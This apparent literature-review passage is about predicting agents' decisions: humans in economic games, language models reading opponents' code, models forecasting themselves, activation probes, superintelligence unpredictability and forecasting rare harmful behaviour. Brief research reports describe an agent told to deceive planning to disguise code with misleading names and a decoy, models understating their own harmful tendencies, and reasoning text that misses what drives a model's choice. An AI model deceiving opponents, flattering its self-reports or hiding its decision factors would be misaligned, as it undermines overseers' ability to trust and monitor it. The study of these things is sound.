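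In *Predicting Decisions in Human Social Interactions Using Real-Time fMRI and Pattern Classification*, Hollmann, Rieger and colleagues (2011) used brain scans to predict decisions in the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide some money, and the other accepts or rejects. If the second player rejects, neither gets anything. The system predicted the second player's decision with about 70 per cent accuracy before the player communicated it. The offer itself also helps predict the decision, because people often reject low offers and seldom reject equal ones. Measuring what the scanner adds would require comparing it with a predictor that uses only the offer.

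### People's own inconsistency

People don't always make the same choice when asked the same question again. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) measured this, along with how accurately AI could simulate individuals. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The participants then answered survey questions, completed a personality test and played five economic games for money. Two weeks later, they answered the same questions and played the same games again.

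The researchers gave the language model Claude Opus 5.5 varying amounts of information about each person and asked it to answer as that person would. The model never saw the person's answer to the question it had to predict. The table shows how often different forecasts matched people's answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances.

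| Forecast | Same answer as the person |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 35% |
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Simulation from age, sex, race, politics and similar facts | 60.4% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation from the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Smaller model trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

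Predicting a person's answers from demographic facts is barely more accurate than always guessing the most common answer. The best simulation from Claude closes about two-thirds of the gap between the accuracy of that guess and the consistency of the person's own answers, and the specially trained model closes about four-fifths.

The results were different in the economic games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, 64 per cent of participants cooperated. Park and colleagues report the correlation between each person's choice and each forecast, which can be converted into informedness if the share of forecasts for each option is also known. The figures that use a person's own earlier choice as the forecast are based on the assumption that about as many people cooperated the second time.

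| Forecast of cooperation or defection | Hit rate | Informedness |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation for everyone | 64% | 0 |
| Simulation from demographic facts | 63% | about 0 |
| Simulation from the interview | 60% | 0.07 |
| The person's own choice two weeks earlier | about 68% | 0.31 |

The interview made the model slightly better at telling cooperators from defectors but lowered its hit rate. The demographic simulation predicted that 98 per cent of people would cooperate, which is a safe guess when most of them do. With the interview, the simulation predicted more defections and was often wrong about who would defect. The interviews also contained little evidence of how people would play. When the researchers had a model look for relevant passages, it found some basis for predicting a person's choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma in only 1 per cent of cases.

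Training on other participants' choices reduced the average error in the five games, but mostly because the trained model predicted the same choices for nearly everyone. One of the study's own measures, the correlation between each person's five choices and the simulated ones, can also be high when a simulation barely distinguishes between people. Even the demographic simulation scores 0.56. Park and colleagues note that this measure largely reflects how well a simulation predicts which games lead people to give or send more. Within a single game, the average correlation was 0.04 for the demographic simulation and 0.11 for the interview simulation, compared with 0.44 for participants' own earlier choices.

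Retest consistency is a useful benchmark, but it is not a strict upper limit. A single earlier choice gives only a rough estimate of how likely a person is to choose each option, and a predictor given the exact probabilities would be right more often. The same applies to the random programs in the 2013 tournament.

Suppose half the participants in the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperate 91 per cent of the time and the other half 37 per cent. On average, 64 per cent would cooperate and about 68 per cent would repeat their choice, much as in the study. A predictor that knew which half each person belonged to would have a hit rate of 77 per cent and an informedness of 0.59, nearly twice the informedness of predicting that people will repeat their earlier choice. The real distribution of tendencies is unknown, so the limit is unknown too. A predictor that examined people just before they chose might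 exceed it, because some of what looks like randomness over two weeks may come from moods or thoughts that the predictor could detect.

Retesting can also make people look more consistent than they are, because some may remember their first answer and repeat it. When the researchers ran the simulations twice, about 95 per cent of the survey answers were the same, compared with 80 per cent for the people they imitate. A simulation like this acts as a fixed best guess about someone and doesn't reproduce how much their answers change.

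### Comparison with the thresholds

Nearly every method described above exceeds evidential decision theory's threshold for one-boxing, if its accuracy carries over to Newcomb's problem. The threshold is an informedness of 0.001, or a hit rate of 50.05 per cent for a predictor equally accurate about one-boxers and two-boxers. The television viewers' informedness of 0.07 is 70 times the threshold. Hagelbarger's machine also had an informedness of about 0.07 if it forecast heads and tails equally well, even though its opponents were trying to be unpredictable. Ordinary experiments could not detect a predictor that only just meets the threshold, because distinguishing a hit rate of 50.05 per cent from chance would take about four million forecasts.

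The Prisoner's Dilemma has a much higher threshold for matching choices, 5/7 (71.4 per cent) with the usual payoffs. To see which predictors are good enough, suppose Column cooperates exactly when he predicts that Row will. If his predictions were as accurate as those in each study, Row could expect the following payoffs.

| Source of Column's forecast | Cooperators recognised | Defectors recognised | Hit rate | Cooperating is worth | Defecting is worth |
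|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-hour conversation (Frank, Gilovich and Regan) | 89% | 40% | 76% | 2.67 | 3.38 |
| Row's own choice two weeks earlier (Park and colleagues) | 75% | 56% | 68% | 2.25 | 2.77 |
| Simulation from an interview (Park and colleagues) | 78% | 30% | 60% | 2.33 | 3.82 |
| Brain scan seconds before (Soon and colleagues) | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.80 | 2.60 |
| Electrodes half a second before (Maoz and colleagues) | 83% | 83% | 83% | 2.49 | 1.68 |

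The last two rows treat the two hands as if they were cooperation and defection, and assume equal accuracy for both.

Whether Row does better by cooperating depends on more than the hit rate. In the first row, the hit rate is 76 per cent, which is above 5/7, yet Row does better by defecting. The students in that experiment rarely suspected anyone of defecting, so a defector had a 60 per cent chance of passing as a cooperator and receiving 5. Cooperation would have been the better choice only if the students had recognised at least 58 per cent of defectors while still recognising 89 per cent of cooperators.

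Only the predictions from electrodes are accurate enough to make cooperation the better choice, and that accuracy was measured in seven patients raising a hand. Pressing a button or raising a hand involves little of the reasoning that goes into deciding whether to trust someone. A deliberate choice might be easier to predict, because it depends on stable values, or harder, because a last-minute argument can change it. Maoz's system had also learned from earlier trials by the same patient, which would not exist for someone who faces Newcomb's problem only once.

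A forecast can also stop being correlated with the target's choice if the target knows what it is based on, as with the predictor that knew only who gambled. In the study by Schniter and Shields, predictions from gender alone had an informedness of 0.32, but such a prediction would give no reason to cooperate to a woman who knew that it was based on her gender. The same is true of a player who remembers the earlier move that her opponent uses to predict her choice. People cannot observe the activity in their own frontopolar cortex, so a forecast based on a brain scan could stay correlated with the choice even if the target knew exactly how the predictor worked.

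## How well language models predict other agents and themselves

Language models can make predictions as well as be predicted. Besides forecasting people's choices, as Centaur does, a model can predict an opponent's choices from its source code or past moves, or say what it would do itself. Researchers can check these forecasts more closely than forecasts of people, because they can run a program or model as often as they like and record every number it computes while choosing.

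### Reading an opponent's code

A language model can read a program much as a human programmer would, without proving anything about it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested this ability with a benchmark called SPARC. It contains 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public library of Python programs. For each one, the model reads the code and predicts whether the strategy will cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers found the correct answers by running each strategy for ten rounds.

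A model might recognise a famous strategy such as tit for tat from its name, so the researchers created a "masked" version in which they removed the programmers' comments and gave the strategies meaningless names. In an "obfuscated" version, they replaced every name in the code with a random string and left only the logic intact.

| Model | Original code | Masked | Obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
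| DeepSeek-V3, reasoning step by step | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4.1, reasoning step by step | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, reasoning step by step | 75.1% | 75.1% | 65.6% |
| Mistral Small, reasoning step by step | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
| Mistral Small, answering at once | 40.2% | 47.3% | 41.5% |

Removing the names from the code lowered the best models' accuracy by only a few points, so these models were mostly following the code's logic. Step-by-step reasoning made a much bigger difference, nearly doubling Mistral Small's accuracy on the original code.

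How to interpret 88 per cent accuracy depends on how many of the strategies cooperate throughout. If half of them do, informedness is 0.76. If the less common answer is correct for 30 per cent of them, informedness could be anywhere from 0.60 to 0.83, depending on how the errors are split between the two answers. In that case, a model that always gave the more common answer would be right 70 per cent of the time.

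Models were less accurate on the 85 strategies that use chance, partly because some of these strategies are hard to predict even with a perfect understanding of their code. For example, a strategy that cooperates except for a random defection one time in 15 has about a 50% chance of defecting at least once in ten rounds, so even a perfect reader of its code would be right about whether it defects only about half the time. A strategy that tosses a coin every round is easier to predict, because it will almost certainly defect at least once.

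OpenAI released o4-mini in April 2025, and current models are much better programmers, so these figures probably understate what models can do now. Even so, they are high enough to matter in a program game. Suppose a reader correctly identifies 88 per cent of both cooperators and defectors, and cooperates exactly when it predicts cooperation. With the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs, cooperating against it earns 2.64 on average and defecting earns 1.48.

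For the strategies in SPARC, running the opponent's code is easier than reading it, and more accurate if the strategy doesn't use chance. Reading is more useful when running the code is unsafe, or when each program would have to run the other and neither would finish.

### Writing programs for each other to read

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Each pair of agents played ten matches of ten rounds. Before each match, an agent could study the opponent's previous program and the results so far. It then described a strategy in words and turned it into Python. During the match, each program received the opponent's current code. Some agents were told only to maximise their score, some to do so cooperatively and without deception, and some to mislead the opponent where that would help.

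The programs inspected each other's code most in the first match and much less afterwards. From the second match on, the agents had an earlier program and a record of play to learn from, and they rewrote their own programs in response. Another model, GPT-4o, judged that only 9.9 per cent of the later strategies did not react to the opponent's previous strategy. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler over time and settled on variants of tit for tat. The agents therefore did most of their predicting between matches, as they wrote their programs, and the programs themselves needed to predict little.

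Agents instructed to deceive did not do much better than their opponents. In a game about collecting coins on a grid, one of them noticed that the opponent's last program followed a fixed rule and ignored the code it received. The agent wrote a program that used this rule to predict the opponent's reply to each of its own possible moves, then picked the move with the best result. It also planned to disguise this look-ahead with harmless-sounding names and a decoy function, but the finished program left out the decoy. The method depends on the opponent keeping the same rule in the next match.

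In another experiment, DeepSeek-V3 wrote ten pairs of programs meant to cooperate with similar opponents. The two programs in each pair had different code, so CliqueBot would have defected, yet they cooperated in 85.5 per cent of their moves. After a round of mutual cooperation, they cooperated again 305 times out of 306. But the instructions also advised the model to consider cooperating at first and to use a rule such as tit for tat if its analysis was inconclusive. Two tit-for-tat players cooperate without comparing code, so the comparison may have contributed little to the cooperation.

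### Forecasting from past moves

Predicting an opponent from its moves alone is harder to test, because researchers usually see what an opponent did but not how likely it was to do it. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) avoids this problem by using computer-controlled opponents with known rules. The game is hide-and-seek, a version of matching pennies in which the seeker wins a point from the hider if their actions match and loses one if they differ.

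Some of the opponents learn. The simplest of these, ToM0, estimates how often the other player chooses each action. ToM1 treats the other player as a ToM0 learner, and ToM2 allows for either a ToM0 or a ToM1 learner. Before every move, the researchers can calculate the probability that the opponent will choose each action, and the opponent's belief, which is its estimate of what the model will do.

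Many models played badly against ToM2. Over matches of 50 rounds, Qwen2.5 72B lost an average of 13.0 points as seeker and 16.1 as hider, winning only about 37 and 34 per cent of rounds. The much smaller 3B version lost only 4.9 and 11.1 points. A player who tossed a coin would have broken even on average, so ToM2 must have been exploiting patterns in the models' choices.

To find out where prediction fails, Xie and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 recorded matches with different kinds of extra information. Its answers could not affect later play. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error of its forecasts of the opponent's true probability.

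| Information besides the past moves | Decisions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The opponent's exact rules, with GPT-5.4 keeping track of the opponent's state | 54 | Forecast within 0.1 percentage points of the true probability in 52 |
| GPT-5.4's own estimate of the opponent's belief | 54 | Best action in 36 (66.7%); typical error 21 points |
| The opponent's true belief | 54 | Best action in 52 (96.3%); typical error 12 points |
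| Nothing | 216 | Typical error 24 to 25 points |

GPT-5.4 could therefore carry out the opponent's calculations when it knew the rules, and could use a correct belief when it had one. Using the belief takes only one step of reasoning, such as inferring that an opponent that is hiding and expects the model to choose the first action will tend to choose the second. The content of the belief mattered, because GPT-5.4 chose worse when the researchers gave it beliefs from other matches.

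GPT-5.4 had much more trouble working out the opponent's belief for itself. With no extra information, its reports of that belief had a typical error of 16 points, while always answering 50 per cent would have given 11. Asking it to state the belief before forecasting the action did not reliably improve the forecast. The past moves contained more information than GPT-5.4 used, since a predictor trained for this task had a typical error of 14 points on the same matches. Unlike GPT-5.4, however, that predictor had been trained on other matches against such opponents.

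Training on forecasts helped a smaller model, Qwen2.5 7B, but only partly made up for missing information. After training with descriptions of each opponent's type and settings, the model had a typical error of 11 points with a description and 23 without one. Xie and colleagues then continued the training, either always including the description or leaving it out half the time. The second method gave a mean squared error about a third lower on matches without a description, but forecasts of ToM0 got worse.

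The samples are small. Each set of 54 decisions comes from only six matches, one for each combination of role and learning opponent, and the nine decisions in a match are not independent. The improvement from 36 to 52 best actions is large enough to be convincing for these opponents, but the study covers only one simple game.

### Winning without accurate forecasts

In matching pennies, a player needs to know only which of the opponent's actions is more likely. Suppose the opponent chooses heads with probability 0.55 in every round. A player who wants to match and forecasts heads with probability 0.95 will always choose heads, which is the best choice, although the squared error of the forecast is 0.16. A forecast of 0.45 has a squared error of only 0.01, but it leads the player to choose tails every time, which is the worse choice.

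A player can also improve by becoming less predictable. Xie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B to choose the winning action in recorded matches. Its average score per match against ToM2 rose from −13.5 points to 2.3 as seeker, and from −14.4 to −1.2 as hider. Both new averages are close to zero, the expected score for choosing by coin toss, so the training may mainly have removed patterns that ToM2 had been exploiting. Another version, trained to state a prediction along with its action, also improved in both roles. Yet on six recorded matches, its probabilities for the opponent's next action were less accurate than a constant 50 per cent, with a mean squared error of 0.131 compared with 0.052.

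In one small experiment with reinforcement learning, the model's average result as seeker improved from −13.7 to −4.3, while the share of opponents' actions it predicted correctly fell from 70 to 60 per cent.

Success against one opponent may also come from a habit that doesn't work against others. Another trained model averaged +38.3 as seeker against a program that repeats its action after a win and switches after a loss, but −8.6 against GPT-5.4.

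### Predicting one's own answers

A language model might have an advantage in predicting itself, because the same network makes both the forecast and the choice. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested this by training two models to predict the same target.

1. They recorded how a model, such as Llama 3.1 70B, responded to many short prompts.
2. They trained that model to answer questions about its own responses. One prompt might ask it to complete "Near the summits of Mount", and the question would be what the second character of its answer would be. If it would answer "Fuji", the correct forecast is "u".
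3. They trained a different model, such as GPT-4o, on the same kind of questions about Llama's responses.
4. They tested both on new types of prompt, without letting either reason in writing first.

Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 31.8 per cent of the time. GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4 per cent of the time, while Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6 per cent of the time. This advantage in self-prediction therefore did not come from one model being better at the task in general. It did not come from too little training either, since GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama stopped improving at about 35 per cent. The comparisons used temperature zero because a model's answers can vary between runs.

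Before they were trained to predict their own behaviour, models did so about as accurately as someone who always named the most common answer. After this training, GPT-4o's predictions also followed later changes in its behaviour. When the researchers trained it further on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and its old behaviour 21.7 per cent, although the extra training included no questions about itself.

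Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates its own answer internally and then works out the property it was asked about. If so, self-prediction is a form of running a copy, but one that has to fit inside a single pass through the network. This would explain why models failed on longer answers. When predicting the main character of a story they would write, or how long their response would be, they did no better than always guessing the most common answer. A predictor with access to the model could instead run it on the prompt.

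The advantage also disappeared when the task was to predict whether a model would change its answer after a user challenged it, which is closer to strategic behaviour. Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5 per cent accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5 per cent. Training in self-prediction did not clearly improve a model's ability to coordinate with copies of itself either.

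Later work has questioned whether models' advantage in predicting themselves comes from introspection. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that two models with different training data may differ in ways that make one a poor predictor of the other, so a fair test has to control for their similarity. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes research that did so and found that models predict similar models better, but get no further benefit when predicting themselves. The paper itself argues that a model does predict itself better, because it uses the same learned concepts to predict its behavior as to produce it, but that this doesn't require any awareness of how it works. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) considers the evidence for privileged access mixed.

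If similarity fully explains why a model can predict itself, a closely related model should predict it almost as well. Models that cooperate in response to a similarity score also rely on similarity to predict their partner, since they treat their own choice as a sign of their partner's.

### What self-reports add

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) studied how well 12 models predict their own behaviour, such as how often they will lie under pressure, which is very different from predicting a single character. They used nine tests of behaviour. In one, a user disputes a model's correct answer to a factual question. They measured how often each model gave way in each school subject, and asked it to predict those rates. They scored the forecasts by their correlation with the measured rates, which is 1 if the two rise and fall together exactly and 0 if they are unrelated.

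| Source of the forecast | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, asked the same about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model, after seeing its own record in other situations | 0.19 |
| Another model, after seeing the same record | 0.28 |
| The model, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, asked the same about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
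| Other models' answers about themselves, after seeing the test questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

More information improved the forecasts, but asking a model about itself did not. A model's answers about itself had a correlation of 0.27 with its own behaviour and 0.25 with that of other models. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models have a reasonable general theory of how AI assistants behave but little knowledge of how individual assistants differ.

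The average behaviour of other models works like a base rate, forecasting a model's behaviour well where models behave alike but not at all where they differ. On one test of whether agents break the policies they are supposed to follow, it had a correlation of −0.09. Self-knowledge would be most valuable in such cases, but models that saw the test questions and were asked about themselves reached only 0.11 on this test.

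Models' self-reports were also biased in their own favour. On tests where a high rate is harmful, the rates models gave for themselves averaged 15 percentage points lower than those they gave for AI agents in general. Larger and newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, showed no clear gain in self-knowledge over smaller ones, although the samples do not rule out a small improvement.

Training a model on a record of its own behaviour taught it to predict that behaviour but also changed how it behaved, so its predictions partly described the model as it was before training. Blandfort and Pawar suggest a reason why Binder and colleagues had more success. A model computes its answer to a single prompt in one pass through the network, and training can teach it to report something about that answer, but no single pass computes how often the model gives way across hundreds of conversations.

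### Reading a decision before the reasoning

Researchers who have a language model's weights can predict its decisions without asking it. They record its activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text, and train a simple statistical model called a probe to predict the decision from them. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes one way to build a probe for yes-or-no questions. Researchers record activations before the language model starts to reason, average them separately for cases where the final answer was "yes" and cases where it was "no", and subtract the "no" average from the "yes" average. The probe then measures how closely the activations in a new case point in the resulting direction.

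In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to models that decide whether to call a tool, such as a search engine, before answering a request. They tested two small reasoning models on two benchmarks, probing each model's activations just before its first word of reasoning.

The measure of accuracy was AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a random case in which the model calls a tool than to a random case in which it doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5, and the probes scored above 0.90 for both models on both benchmarks. An AUROC of 0.90 implies that some cut-off has an informedness of at least 1 − √0.2, or about 0.55, compared with about 0.2 for predictions from the brain scans of people about to press a button. If a probe could predict cooperation and defection this well, evidential decision theory would recommend cooperating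 with a player who relied on it, given the usual payoffs.

Tool calls are probably easier to predict than moves in a game, because the request often shows whether a tool is needed. Someone who read only the request and the list of tools might also predict them well, so the AUROC alone doesn't show that the probe found a decision. Esakkiraja and colleagues tested this by changing the activations along the direction that separates the two choices. When the models reasoned, the strongest change reversed the decision in 11 to 79 per cent of cases, depending on the model, the benchmark and which choice the change favoured. Changes along an unrelated direction didn't reverse any decisions.

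The written reasoning often supported the new decision. In one case, a user asked the model to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. The unaltered model generated a reply explaining that it couldn't play the song. After the change, it generated reasoning that led to setting the volume to 100.

The probe's readings at the start and end of the reasoning agreed in just over 80 per cent of cases, so some decisions may have changed in between. *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) describes a clearer case of a decision forming during reasoning. Qwen3 8B followed a group conversation and decided at each point whether to speak or stay silent. When it reasoned first, probes could read the decision only once the reasoning was under way, but after the researchers trained it to answer directly, probes could read the decision from the prompt.

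The same experiment shows that a copy must reason to predict an original that reasons. When the right choice was to stay silent, the untrained model spoke 99 per cent of the time without reasoning and 23 per cent of the time with it. A predictor that ran the model without its reasoning to save time would usually get these cases wrong. Mendi and Bent also warn that a probe's hit rate can be misleading in this task, because speaking was right at only about 13 per cent of points.

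*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) applies similar methods to a model playing the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The researchers could track both the model's beliefs about the game and its choice of action. Once its beliefs had settled, the model rarely revised them, even when this led to poor decisions that added up over later rounds. Such a model should become easier to predict as the game goes on. The activations also contained concepts that influenced the model's reasoning but never appeared in its text, so a predictor that reads only the text can miss some of the influences on the model's choice.

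## Predicting an agent more capable than the predictor

### The argument from superior capability

According to a well-known argument, a predictor can't always correctly forecast the choices of an agent that is better than it at the task. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an article in an online encyclopedia about AI alignment, gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play as well as Deep Blue by making the predicted moves. Its programmers couldn't play that well, so they couldn't have predicted all its moves. The idea is named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. When he tried to write about a character with greatly increased intelligence, an editor told him that neither he nor anyone else could write that story.

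Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, turns the idea into a proof about superintelligence, meaning a system smarter than any person.

1. Suppose a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. That person could then make the same decisions.
3. The person would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence, which contradicts the definition.

The proof rules out only the ability to predict every decision, and Yampolskiy accepts that forecasts can be better than random guesses. A predictor can even forecast most of a strong player's moves correctly and still play much worse. Suppose it is right about 95 per cent of them. Over a game of 40 moves, someone who played the predicted moves would depart from the strong player's choices twice on average, and either departure could lose the game.

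Arbital also makes an exception for very simple, closed domains, where people may already know the best way to play. In noughts and crosses, no superintelligence can outplay a child who has learned the right moves. The argument has even less force in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where anyone can cooperate or defect. A less capable agent can correctly predict that a superintelligence will cooperate, since doing so doesn't make the predictor any smarter. The superintelligence may still be hard to predict if its choice depends on reasoning that nobody else would think of, but its superior ability alone doesn't prove that it is.

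### Borrowed computing power and recognisable moves

The proof also assumes that the predictor relies only on their own abilities. A beginner running a copy of Deep Blue could predict every move Deep Blue makes. She could also play as well as Deep Blue by playing the moves her copy chose, so step 2 still holds, but nobody would call her a great chess player. Brcic and Yampolskiy's survey of impossibility results marks the proof as not fully rigorous because it depends on the definition of "superhuman".

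Without the computer, the predictor could in principle follow Deep Blue's instructions on paper. She would understand each step but lack the time to finish. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so working through three minutes of its calculations at one position a minute would take her about 68,000 years.

A person may also recognise a good move that they would never have found. This doesn't help much in chess, because a position usually has only a few dozen legal moves, and someone who could recognise the best one on sight could find it by considering each in turn. It is more useful when there are too many possibilities to check. For example, finding the prime factors of a very long number is hard, but checking them takes one multiplication. A person who can't find the factors can't predict which numbers a better mathematician will write down, but can predict that they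 will multiply to give the original number.

### Forecasting the result without the moves

In chess, under the Elo rating system, a player rated 1,000 points above an opponent can expect to score 1/(1 + 10^(−1000/400)), or 99.7 per cent of the available points. A spectator who knows only the two ratings can therefore be almost certain who will win but have little idea what the next move will be.

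Arbital shows that this confidence doesn't come from forecasts of individual moves. Suppose a spectator who knows nothing about chess gives each of Deep Blue's 20 legal moves a probability of 5 per cent, and another program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random with those probabilities. The spectator's forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, but the spectator expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. If Deep Blue makes a move that looks poor, it has probably found something the spectator missed, whereas RandomBlue has probably blundered if it makes the same move.

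To forecast the outcome, the predictor needs to know what the agent is trying to achieve and how good it is at achieving it. The predicted outcome must also be one the agent can bring about. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, notes that a novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows what to expect of it in the wider world. A system that can act in many more ways is harder for the novice to predict.

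Some forecasts might hold even for a superintelligence. Yampolskiy quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who expects one to spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light and arrange matter according to values its creators might influence. The physicist Michael Nielsen argues that the laws of physics would still rule out some possibilities. Nobody can yet check these forecasts, and Bostrom's more detailed ones require knowing what the system values.

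Knowing an agent's goal is often not enough to predict its choice in a strategic setting. An observer might know that a superintelligent player in the Prisoner's Dilemma wants as many points as possible, and that its opponent is an exact copy. Evidential decision theory recommends cooperating and causal decision theory recommends defecting, although both aim at the highest payoff. The observer can't work out which theory the player follows just from knowing that it is very good at pursuing that goal.

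### Strength and predictive skill in chess

Chess can also show whether a more capable agent is better at predicting a less capable one. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) tested this with 10,000 games from the website Lichess at each of nine skill levels. After excluding opening moves and moves that players made in a hurry, the study had about 500,000 positions at each level. For each position, it compared the human's move with a program's forecast.

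Two of the programs were engines built to win, so their forecast was the move they would have played. Stockfish, which searches through possible continuations, matched 33 to 41 per cent of human moves. Leela, a neural network that learned by playing against itself, matched up to 46 per cent. The researchers then trained Maia, a set of networks with a similar design, on human games. The best of these matched 52.9 per cent.

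Limiting how many moves ahead Stockfish searched made it play worse chess but didn't make it better at predicting weak players' moves. The version that searched furthest ahead was the best of them at predicting players of almost every level. Stockfish's mistakes at low depth apparently differ from the ones people make. Maia can target a skill level because each version was most accurate for players rated close to those whose games it was trained on.

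Later studies used other test positions, so the two columns of figures below are not comparable with each other.

| Program | Aim | *Maia-2* (2024) | Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, three search depths | Win | 38–40% | – |
| Leela, three versions | Win | 44–45% | – |
| Maia | Predict human moves | 51.4% (best single version) | 51.6% (version closest to the player's rating) |
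| Maia-2 | Predict human moves | 53.3% | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | Predict text | – | 53.7% |
| Allie | Predict human moves | – | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | Predict human moves | – | 57.1% |

Guessing at random among 20 legal moves would be right 5 per cent of the time, so all these programs predict people's moves much better than chance. *Maia-2* points out that the same player doesn't always make the same move in the same position, so no program can get close to 100 per cent.

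Maia-3, the latest in the series, came out in 2026. Monroe and colleagues made it by training a network on human games. They also trained the same basic network design on games that Leela had played against itself, which made Leela more than 100 rating points stronger, and the new Leela beat Stockfish in several tournaments. The training games therefore determine whether a network of this design predicts human players or beats them.

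*Matilda* (2026) describes Maia-3 as the most accurate predictor of human moves. A later program, *Otter* (2026), reached 55.2 per cent accuracy on a different set of games by using the earlier moves and the time on the clock, compared with 47.6 per cent from the position alone. The paper compares it only with the published figure for Maia-2, so it is unclear whether it is more accurate than Maia-3. According to *Matilda*, training a Maia model further on one person's games makes it 4 to 5 percentage points more accurate at predicting that person's moves, but this takes at least 5,000 games.

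Looking ahead is essential to strong play, but it made the original Maia 5 to 10 points less accurate at predicting human moves. Looking ahead may lead the program to reject natural moves whose drawbacks a human player would overlook. But Allie gained 0.2 points from a search method adapted to human play.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also compared the programs with one another, which shows how well a model of ordinary players can predict a strong engine. The Maia version trained on players rated about 1900 matched the strongest Leela's move in 63 per cent of positions, and the version trained on players rated about 1100 matched it in 57 per cent. The strongest Stockfish they tested matched it in only 47 per cent. Yampolskiy suggests a rule of thumb that the further a target's intelligence exceeds the predictor's, the more surprising its actions are. The rule fails here, perhaps partly because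 Maia and Leela have similar networks.

Playing strength alone therefore doesn't make a good predictor. Using an engine's own choice of move to predict an amateur's doesn't work well because the two players are too different. But the engines had no information about how people play, and a highly capable system that had studied human games might predict people better than any of the programs in the table.

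### Less computing power than the target

A predictor may have the target's code but lack the computing power to run it. The time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965, measures how much less computing time the predictor must have than the target for mistakes to be unavoidable. The target in the proof is a program with a time limit. It receives another program's code as input, runs that program to get a forecast of its own answer to the same input, and gives the opposite answer. If time runs out before it gets the forecast, it answers "no".

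Any forecasting program that the target has time to finish running makes a wrong forecast when the input is that program's own code. In the standard proof, running another program multiplies its running time by roughly the logarithm of the number of steps. A target with a trillion steps can therefore finish running forecasters that use up to about 25 billion steps, ignoring constant factors. A predictor below that limit must sometimes be wrong about this target, even if it has the target's complete code. Unlike undecidability, this limit disappears if the predictor has enough extra time.

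The mistakes may be rare, as with the halting problem. The proof guarantees them only on inputs that contain the predictor's own code, and the target may never receive such an input.

The theorem also doesn't show that most programs are like this target. A program that adds up all the whole numbers from one to a billion needs about a billion steps, but the formula n(n + 1)/2 gives the answer in three. Even when predicting a process in detail requires simulating every step, its large-scale behaviour may be much easier to calculate. Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld, whose work Yampolskiy cites, found that this is true of some processes.

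Monroe and colleagues trained a network on games played by the chess engine Leela, which evaluated about 600 positions before each move. The network was trained to predict, using a single evaluation, which moves that search would favour. It then solved 93.5 per cent of a set of 10,000 chess puzzles without any search. This is strong evidence that much of what Leela finds by searching can be predicted with a small fraction of the computation.

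### From behaviour in tests to behaviour in use

Nobody can prove what a large AI system will do in every situation or test it in all of them, so developers forecast its behaviour in use from its behaviour in tests. This can work well for a system's general level of skill. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicted newly released models' scores on standard tests from older models' scores and a few of the new models' own. For GPT-4.1, the median error was 7.3 points with one known score and 2.4 points with ten.

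Harmful behaviour is harder to forecast because it may be too rare to show up in a test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely each test question is to produce the behaviour, even if the question hasn't produced it yet. They then extrapolate from the riskiest questions. In this method, the negative logarithm of the highest of these probabilities shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of questions grows tenfold.

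Suppose the riskiest question in a hundred produces the behaviour 0.1 per cent of the time, and the riskiest in a thousand 1 per cent of the time. The negative logarithms of these probabilities are 6.9 and 4.6, so the first is 1.5 times the second. Dividing 4.6 by 1.5 twice, once for each further tenfold increase in the number of questions, gives 2.05, which corresponds to a probability of 13 per cent for the riskiest question in 100,000. A developer who asked each of the thousand questions once might see no harmful answer.

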